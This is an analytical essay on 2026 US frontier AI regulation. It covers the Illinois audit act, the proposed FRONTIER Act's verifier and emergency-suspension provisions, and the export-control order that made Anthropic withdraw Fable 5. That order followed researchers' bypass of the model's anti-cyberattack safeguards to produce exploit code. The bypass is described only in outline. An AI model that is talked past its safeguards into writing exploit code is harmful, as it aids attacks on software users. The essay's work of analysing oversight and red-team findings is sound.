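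The federal position has a serious argument behind it. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, the Republican who proposed the Utah bill, thinks states should deal with issues like fraud and children's online safety, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A pathogen made with a model's help would spread beyond Illinois, and a federal auditor could have more expertise and better access to classified intelligence. But Fiefia also argues that states have had to step in because Congress has not acted. Pritzker gave the same reason when he signed the act (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

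The argument shows that a good federal audit would be better than a state one, but not that Illinois has to wait for it. The act lets a developer follow a federal law instead, once the state has found that the federal law requires audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. Kwame Raoul, the Attorney General who would enforce the act today, joined 25 other attorneys general in September in asking Congress to regulate AI and leave states able to oversee the industry (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026)).

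### The commerce clause

The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have inferred that a state may not unduly obstruct this commerce even when Congress has passed no law on the subject, a rule known as the dormant commerce clause. Courts are most likely to strike down a state law under this rule when it favours local businesses over outsiders. The Illinois act does not do this, because it imposes the same duty on every large developer.

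A challenger would need other arguments. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) summarizes two that xAI made when it sued Colorado in April 2026. The company argued that Colorado was regulating conduct outside its borders because the state's law applied to any system that affected even one resident. It also argued that the law failed the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a state law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

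The first argument has been much weaker since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork eaten there comes from other states. The Supreme Court rejected the producers' challenge and refused to treat a state law as almost automatically invalid just because its main practical effects are in other states.

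Illinois drafted its audit duty less carefully than California drafted its pork rule, which applied to pork sold in California. The Illinois section on audits does not mention any connection with the state, although the registration rule covers companies that develop, deploy or operate a model at least partly in Illinois. A court would probably require one anyway, but legislators could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that limits the audit duty to companies that have to register.

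The *Pike* test also favours Illinois for now. An audit that costs a million dollars or so is a small burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and protecting residents from a disaster is a substantial benefit, though nobody can yet measure how much an audit contributes to that protection. The burden would grow if many states demanded separate audits. Illinois has no rule for accepting an audit done for another state, so it should add one before other states copy its law.

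### No lawsuit so far

Nobody appears to have sued over the Illinois act as of early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a November 29 review of the dispute, mentions lawsuits against Colorado but none against Illinois.

The Colorado case would be little help to a challenger. The Justice Department joined xAI's suit, but it argued that the law required discrimination by race and sex, an issue that safety audits don't raise. Colorado replaced the law in May before any court had ruled on it, so the commerce clause arguments remain untested against a state AI law of this kind.

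A judge might also find a lawsuit filed now premature, because the audits are more than a year away. Anthropic and OpenAI would find it awkward to challenge a law they endorsed. xAI is more likely to sue, since it has already sued California and Colorado over AI laws. It could have a concrete dispute with Illinois as early as January 1, 2027, when large developers must register and start paying their share of the system's running costs.

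## The FRONTIER Act: a proposed federal audit system

Congress has not passed a federal audit law that could replace the Illinois one. The most developed proposal is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced on July 23, 2026. It would go further than the Illinois law by requiring the largest developers to let outsiders judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

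The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that its two sponsors released on June 4. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would have required every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed auditor every six months. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that these auditors would have judged both compliance and adequacy. The sponsors split up the draft because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which limits the adequacy review to the largest companies.

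### Two tiers of developer

The text that the U.S. House of Representatives received sorts frontier developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months:

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI spending | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Duty | Yearly compliance audit | The same audit, plus continuing adequacy assessments |
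| Who does the work | Any competent outsider | A licensed IVO for the assessments |
| Reports | Once a year | For the assessments, at least every six months |

The Act would cover only developers that meet both the revenue and the spending test, so a company with $2 billion from investors and no product would be exempt here too, until it had earned $50 million over three years. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system and could raise the thresholds, including the one for computing power, but not lower them. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to amend the law before anyone could require an audit.

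The yearly audit closely follows the Illinois one but would be stronger in two respects. The auditor would have a right of access to staff and systems, whereas Illinois mentions only "materials". The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which would make it harder for a developer to pass by promising almost nothing.

The IVO assesses the framework, the developer's governance, and how the developer monitors and responds to risks. The assessment includes models that the developer uses only internally. The developer may impose security rules on the IVO only if they are narrowly tailored, and the IVO must record in its report any serious limit on its access.

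These assessments would start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and the first licence came that autumn, the first report might not arrive until spring 2029. Because the year runs from that first licence, the Under Secretary could delay the duty indefinitely by licensing nobody.

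### What follows a bad finding

If, for example, an IVO's tester gets past a very large developer's safeguards against biological weapons, the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. Within 14 days the developer must tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days to sign an opinion on whether that is enough. By day 30 the developer must send the Under Secretary a further report containing this opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report. The Under Secretary and the US Attorney General can read the unredacted version on request, but Illinois officials cannot demand it.

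But the developer could reply on day 14 that it will change nothing. The bill penalizes developers for missing these deadlines, refusing access or misleading the government, but not for ignoring the IVO's advice. The Under Secretary could order another assessment and might be able to require some corrective action through the licensing rules, though the bill's wording on this is vague. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the IVO model, welcomed the bill but asked Congress to let the government push companies to fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. This is the most important improvement the bill needs, because most bad findings will concern weaknesses nobody is exploiting yet.

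The government's powers become much stronger if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that finds one must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model, including its development and its use inside the company. A provisional order can take effect immediately, without notice if there is no time for it, and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with new evidence. The penalty for defying an order is up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison for anyone who does so wilfully.

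A developer could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. A mistaken order could therefore keep a model off the market for weeks while only the Secretary's own department heard the developer's other objections. California's proposal, which lets a developer go to court as soon as it has complied with the order, is fairer and no slower.

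The wording also leaves unclear when the power applies. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the definition covers any such chance that exists today, even if the disaster is years away. A judge would probably expect more urgency, but Congress should specify how much.

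### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

An IVO must decide whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

An example with invented figures shows how this might work. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits but might help someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it assesses safety rules, so the epidemic would cost about $13 trillion. If the probability of the epidemic is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $13 billion and the model passes. If it is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $130 billion and the model fails. No existing test can distinguish between those two probabilities, so two honest IVOs could easily reach opposite verdicts.

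The standard also doesn't require cheap precautions. Suppose the probability is 1 in 1,000, and a $50 million filter would halve it. The filter would prevent $6.5 billion in expected losses, but the model would pass without it. American negligence law has a better test. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a barge owner was careless if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it prevented. An IVO could apply that test more reliably, because comparing a model with and without a filter is easier than estimating all the benefits the model will ever provide.

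Weighing total benefits against total risks also hides how they are distributed. Customers and investors get most of the benefits, while other people bear much of the risk. A very profitable model could be allowed to endanger more people than a less useful one, even though those people never agreed to the risk.

Specialists at an IVO are the right people to estimate how often a safeguard fails, but they have no special claim to decide how many deaths society should risk for faster medical research, especially when their client wants a particular answer. Someone the public can hold responsible should make that decision. The Under Secretary already has to write minimum requirements for assessments after public comment, and could use them to set a maximum tolerable probability for a disaster of a given size. IVOs would then judge whether each model's risk is within that limit.

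Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers licensed IVOs to detailed technical standards in the statute, because methods need to change as models do. He is right about methods, but a limit on deaths doesn't go out of date in the same way, and the Under Secretary could revise it without waiting for Congress. An official might set the limit badly or under political pressure, but everyone could see it and dispute it.

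### Can Congress give this work to private firms?

A developer that disliked an IVO's verdict could argue that the Constitution does not let Congress give government power to a private body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, with the miners' agreement, set working hours for the whole industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the producers who made the rules had interests opposed to their competitors'. Congress then passed a new law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

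Later cases mostly depend on how much control officials keep. A 2020 law let a private authority write and enforce safety rules for horse racing. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the law in 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the rules. Congress gave the commission that power, and the Sixth Circuit then upheld the law. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the new rule-making arrangement but objected that the authority could investigate and punish people with too little official supervision. In 2025 the Supreme Court told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider.

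The Supreme Court had just decided *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service. A private company estimates how much money the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the estimates to set the fees that telephone companies pay. The Court upheld the arrangement six to three. It regarded the company as an adviser because the commission makes the decision.

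A private body's financial interests can matter even when an official takes part. Congress told Amtrak, the passenger railway, to develop performance standards jointly with a federal agency. The standards also affected freight railways that shared the tracks. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that Amtrak counted as part of the government for this purpose. An appeals court nevertheless struck down the arrangement the next year because a self-interested company was helping to regulate its competitors. An IVO that did paid work for one developer while assessing another would invite a similar complaint.

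The FRONTIER Act would probably survive a general challenge. An IVO cannot start work until an official approves its methods, and it cannot fine a developer or stop a model. Only the Secretary can issue an emergency order, and a judge must agree before anyone collects a penalty.

The risk would grow if the licensing rules made an IVO's recommendations automatically binding. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), an appeals court stopped FINRA, a private body that supervises stockbrokers, from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. A developer could similarly demand an official review before having to redesign a product on an IVO's orders.

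This suggests a way to close the gap that Fathom identified. The Under Secretary could hear the developer's objections to a recommendation, then decide whether to make it an order. Officials would keep the final decision, and a serious finding would have consequences before the danger became an emergency.

### Licences, lawsuits and fees

The main penalty an IVO faces is losing its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO misled the government about its methods, lost its independence from the industry or let its methods become obsolete. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke it if a model the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless the IVO showed that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out.

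This rule would discourage lenient reports, but it could encourage defensive ones. An IVO that lists 80 possible improvements can later point to whichever one mattered, while the developer struggles to tell which are urgent. Revocation is also a drastic penalty when there are only a few IVOs, so the Under Secretary might hesitate to use it, as prosecutors did with KPMG. The bill sets no fines for an IVO that breaks the rules, although knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime.

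Victims would have little legal recourse against a careless IVO. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted a liability shield for IVOs in the June draft, and the July bill also has one. If a catastrophic risk materialized, victims could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. The definition of wilful misconduct comes from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medicines. A town that lost $3 billion in property could recover nothing from the IVO, even if the IVO had deliberately hidden the danger. The town could still sue the developer, which the immunity does not cover.

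Some protection from lawsuits makes sense, since few firms would risk bankruptcy for a fee of a few million dollars. But the bill goes too far. Investors have been able to sue accountants over false certificates since 1933, and accounting firms still take the work. Capping damages for negligence, but not for deliberate concealment, would keep IVOs insurable and still let victims sue.

The shield is harder to defend because developers would still choose and pay their IVOs. The licensing rules must address conflicts of interest and IVOs' sources of funding, but the bill doesn't stop a developer from replacing a critical IVO with a friendlier one. Fathom wants a "competitive market" of verifiers. Competition improves a product when the buyer wants a better one, but some developers will want an easier assessment.

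One promising safeguard in the bill lets the Under Secretary require a further assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. These checks may do less here than in Gujarat, where they were part of a larger reform, but an IVO will have a stronger reason to be accurate if it expects a second team to check some of its findings. Congress should require a set number of these checks each year and let the Under Secretary choose who carries them out. The bill would also have Congress's own auditors, at the Government Accountability Office, report yearly on whether IVOs are independent enough.

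### What a violation would cost

The bill's ordinary penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fines compare as follows:

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.01% |
| EU AI Act | $300 million | 3% |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting a year | $365 million | 3.65% |
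| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order for a year | $3.65 billion | 36.5% |

Under the federal bill, openly refusing an audit would no longer be cheaper than having one. At $1 million a day, the fine could exceed the cost of a moderately thorough audit within a week. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, so few refusals would last a year. State attorneys general who signed up to receive the reports could bring cases too, which would matter if the federal government lost interest in enforcement.

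The ordinary federal fine does not depend on revenue, so how it compares with the AI Act's fine depends on the size of the company. Below about $12 billion in revenue, a violation lasting a year could cost more than the AI Act's maximum. At $100 billion, the same violation would cost about 0.4 percent of revenue, while the European maximum would still be 3 percent. The federal fine is also small for a serious violation that ends quickly. If a developer hid a dangerous test result for three days and then disclosed it, the maximum fine for that violation would be $3 million. Congress should add a penalty based on revenue for such cases.

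Daily fines also put pressure on a developer that has a reasonable objection, such as that an IVO's demand for all staff messages is far too broad. The bill gives the developer no quick way to have a neutral person review the demand, and the potential fine grows every day it refuses. The developer wouldn't have to pay anything until a court ruled, but if it faced a potential fine of $90 million after three months, it might give in to a demand that a judge would have rejected. The hearing procedure that the Supreme Court described in the *Patel* hotel case would solve this if daily fines began to accrue only after a ruling.

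### Why OpenAI supports federal audits

On September 9, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules and said the company would rather have independent assessments required by federal law than by the states (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). Five days later, he discussed the FRONTIER Act's verification provision with one of the bill's sponsors. "We made clear that we can support it," he told reporters (Diario Libre, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA*, 2026, citing Politico). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as OpenAI's first support for a federal audit mandate but adds that the company backs only parts of the bill.

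OpenAI has commercial reasons to want audits. Internazionale's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, and audited safeguards may reassure investors. A favourable audit could also help OpenAI defend itself in court. When OpenAI asked California for stricter rules in August, Fortune (2026) raised the suspicion that it wanted rules that would keep smaller competitors out.

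The moat theory does not fit these audits well. Any company that would need one has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. If each audit cost $1 million, three of them would add at most 0.3 percent to that. OpenAI would probably gain more from one federal rule replacing several state ones. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published in June, proposed a national framework based on existing state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the blueprint left "severe risk" undefined and would have a Commerce Department office develop the missing test methods with the companies being tested.

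Consent can still count when it is self-interested, since most people sign contracts because they expect to benefit. But OpenAI has consented to very little. Its statement that it "can support" one provision does not commit it to the final wording, the fines or a particular IVO, and it cannot consent for xAI or Meta. Its support does make it hard for the company to argue later that such audits are unworkable or that it did not expect the duty.

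### The effect on state law

Under the bill as introduced, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The word "new" therefore seems to mean any duty beyond the federal ones, but a court could read it as exempting duties that states had already enacted. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and set rules for their own purchases. California's registration law for auditors might also survive, because it imposes duties on auditors rather than developers.

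Congress clearly has the power to override state law in this area, and it represents voters in every state that a disaster might reach. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, praised its uniform standards as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork." The technology trade group CCIA claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that this estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging audits of a few huge companies.

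As written, the override would leave some companies without any audit. For example, Illinois would require an audit of a frontier developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that has spent $900 million on AI over three years, but the federal bill would not, because the company falls short of its spending threshold. The bill would still stop Illinois from requiring the audit, since the ban protects AI developers of every size. The ban also has no delayed start, while the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up federal incident reporting, so California could lose its reporting rule up to six months before a federal replacement was in place.

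Opposition to overriding state law had already damaged the June draft, which would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a protest letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless this provision was narrowed. At the panel Keith covered, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said that "three years is a lifetime in AI", so the July bill's ban should worry him more because it has no expiry date, although it is narrower in subject.

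### The November rewrite

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would override only less protective state laws. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting. Developers would face added disclosure and audit duties when they use AI to develop further models largely without people, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

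A federal minimum is better than a ban, because a state could respond if the federal government neglected its duty or licensed nobody. But it would not settle every conflict. The Illinois audit covers some duties outside the safety framework but gives the auditor weaker access, so a court would have trouble deciding whether it is more or less protective than the federal audit. Congress could avoid much of the litigation by requiring states to accept the federal report and letting them ask only for what it omits.

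Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who will join the House leadership in January, is also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would compete with the rewrite. His AI Kill Switch Act, already before the House, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that this bill excludes incidents during structured testing, where the attack on Hugging Face began. The FRONTIER Act fits that attack much better because its definition of a reportable incident includes loss of control over a model and has no general exception for tests.

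Obernolte told an industry audience in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December. Accounts of the rewrite from late November mention neither a hearing nor a committee vote. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats will then have majorities in both chambers, but not the two-thirds needed to override a veto by President Trump. Trahan could probably get a bill through the House without Obernolte, but she would need Republican votes to pass one that the president opposed.

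## The US government's use of export controls in June 2026

In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Congress designed these controls mainly to keep weapons and sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries. No law required Anthropic to undergo an audit, and Lutnick did not ask for one. Six weeks later, sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model.

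### The executive order of June 2

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified method of measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had the same deadline to set up a voluntary framework that would let developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers and officials would choose those partners together.

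The order says that it does not authorize any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. It also gives nobody a right to sue over how officials apply it, so a developer that volunteers for review has no remedy under the order if it is slow or unfair. The review is much narrower than an audit, because officials test what a model can do to computer systems and do not check whether the developer followed its own safety framework.

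### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Anyone could use Fable, which had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners working on cyber defence could use it. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after learning of the researchers' report.

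Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply (Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*). The company could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

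Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). However, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had described their evidence only orally.

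The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes his claim that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic's view in an open letter, but the Amazon report was not public, so most outsiders could not check either side's claims against it.

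The dispute ended in a private settlement. On June 26, Lutnick let approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. An audit law might impose similar duties, but every developer could read them in advance.

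### How export law gives such power

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence for exporting sensitive goods, software and technology. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, which is how the letter could cover engineers in Anthropic's own offices. The department usually publishes such requirements as rules, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately. Rozenshtein notes that the department had used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

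The company has few procedural protections. The department does not have to warn it or hear its side first. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs the export bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)). A company can appeal to the Under Secretary within 45 days, but the restriction normally stays in force during the appeal. In this case, Kessler would have been reviewing a letter that his superior had signed.

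Courts offer only limited help to companies that want to challenge export decisions. The 2018 act exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. Cremean (2026), a law review article on the export statute, concludes that courts will uphold agencies' export decisions.

Anthropic complied quickly largely because of the penalties. Someone who wilfully violates export controls can go to prison for up to 20 years, whereas Illinois will have to win a civil case to collect at most $1 million for a first missed audit. An order to switch off a public model is also unusually easy to enforce, because anyone with an account can see whether the company has obeyed.

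### What Anthropic could have contested

Anthropic's best legal argument was that using a model over the internet is not an export, because the model's weights stay on the company's servers and the customer receives only its answers. Rozenshtein points out that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, a step that would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

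The government could argue that some of the model's outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. But this would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those outputs. According to a Harvard Law Review blog essay, the export bureau has said that merely potential access does not count as releasing technology. The bureau had also rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on its control list. The government's case was stronger for foreign employees who could access the weights, but barring them might have removed some of the people needed to fix the flaw.

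A court can still hear a claim that an official acted wholly outside a statute, though such claims rarely succeed. Anthropic might also have relied on the First Amendment. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled that requiring an export licence for encryption code unconstitutionally restrained speech. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the judges settled the question. Access to a running model is less like speech than a programmer's published code, so the ruling might not have helped Anthropic.

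A third possible claim was retaliation. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the company was challenging the designation in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. But Anthropic would have had to show that hostility caused the order, and the Amazon report gave officials a separate reason to act.

Anthropic complied, said publicly that it disagreed, and negotiated. This was probably the sensible commercial choice, since even a successful lawsuit could have taken longer than 19 days, but it meant that no judge ruled on whether the government had the power it used.

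### The request to OpenAI

Officials got similar results from OpenAI without issuing an order. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, citing security concerns, had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. The next day OpenAI released it to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says the government had approved the companies, while OpenAI said only that it had shared their names with the government.

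OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It had agreed because it thought this was the best route to a broad release within weeks. The limits ended on July 8. A White House official denied that the government had cleared the model, telling Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

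OpenAI was legally free to refuse the request, but the request came 13 days after the government had shut down its main rival's best models. The Supreme Court considered a similar kind of request in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had written to book distributors about titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It could not ban a book, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited to ask what action they had taken. The Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the distributors had formally been free to refuse. Courts have not settled how far releasing a model counts as speech, and nobody has shown that officials threatened OpenAI. Still, a company's agreement is weak evidence of consent when the officials asking have just shown what they can do to a company that refuses.

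The limits also applied only to customers, so they did not affect OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. One of those tests led to the attack on Hugging Face a few days after the limits ended.

### Licensing in practice

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". He argues that the framework, the order to Anthropic and the request to OpenAI together amount to such a system, though no single step created it. Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and had made the argument in August in its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right, reached much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day OpenAI began its limited release.

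The description is persuasive as an account of how a developer now has to plan a release, but it understates what is missing. AI developers have acquired much of the burden of a licensing system without the protections of an ordinary licence, which comes with published criteria, an application and a decision that the applicant can appeal. A drug company that fails to get approval, for example, can at least find out which evidence was inadequate.

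### A framework the public cannot read

Officials finished the voluntary framework on time, then told a handful of technology companies on August 4 that the government would not publish it. Some in the industry feared that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew little about (Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*). Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

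Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued four federal bodies. It also asked who the "trusted partners" were and what legal authority the government relied on. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports that the White House says national security tests may contain classified information. A spokesperson added that unclassified material was not automatically something "we are going to broadcast to everyone".

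In September the two sides reached an agreement in the lawsuit, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November. In a letter of October 30, the government identified 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld all of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), they include a seven-page document dated July 31, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government claimed that this document was covered by exemptions for classified information, information protected by another statute, and privileged internal communications.

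The third exemption looks doubtful for a finished policy that officials have already explained to companies, because courts have long held that it does not protect an agency's final rules. The other two are harder to judge without seeing the document. Even if parts of it are properly classified, it is hard to believe that all seven pages would help an attacker.

In June, officials also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests models, to stop publishing its assessments (Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. If so, the government's most credible experts had a view on the central question in the dispute, but the public knows of it only from Anthropic.

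### Was the government's demand legitimate?

The two interventions do poorly on the tests of legitimate authority that apply to an audit:

| | Order to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export law, which may not cover remote use | None needed if OpenAI was free to refuse |
| Published standard | None | None |
| Equal treatment | Applied to one company | Applied to one company, in a milder form |
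| Reasons | A general danger, with evidence given orally | General security concerns |
| Review | Appeal inside the department; little help from courts | None, because there was no order to appeal |

Equal treatment is the most disputed of these. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities. But Anthropic also described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable was Mythos 5 with safeguards, so bypassing them was potentially more dangerous than bypassing those of a weaker model. Conner, who distrusts the administration, accepts that its action may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

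The best defence of the government rests on what officials knew on June 12. They had a report that someone had partly bypassed Fable's safeguards, and they could not know by the end of the day how much further the technique would go. If it had unlocked the model's full abilities, any criminal with an account could have used the best hacking model in the world. Publishing the details would have shown attackers where to look, and holding a hearing would have given them time to act. An unnamed official told Politico that the government had tried persuasion first, and called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours".

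This is a good argument for acting quickly on incomplete evidence, and for keeping the technique secret until Anthropic had blocked it. It does not explain why the restrictions lasted 19 days without independent review. American judges regularly examine classified evidence in private, so one could have examined the Amazon report within a few days. The argument is even weaker for the framework, which officials had two months to write. They could classify only the tests and publish which models the framework covers, who decides, and how a developer can object.

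### What an audit statute would change

According to Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AISI, several private organizations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before its release. But there was no agreed standard for how serious a bypass must be to require withdrawing a model. Anthropic considers perfect protection impossible at present, so a rule that any bypass justifies a recall would stop almost every release.

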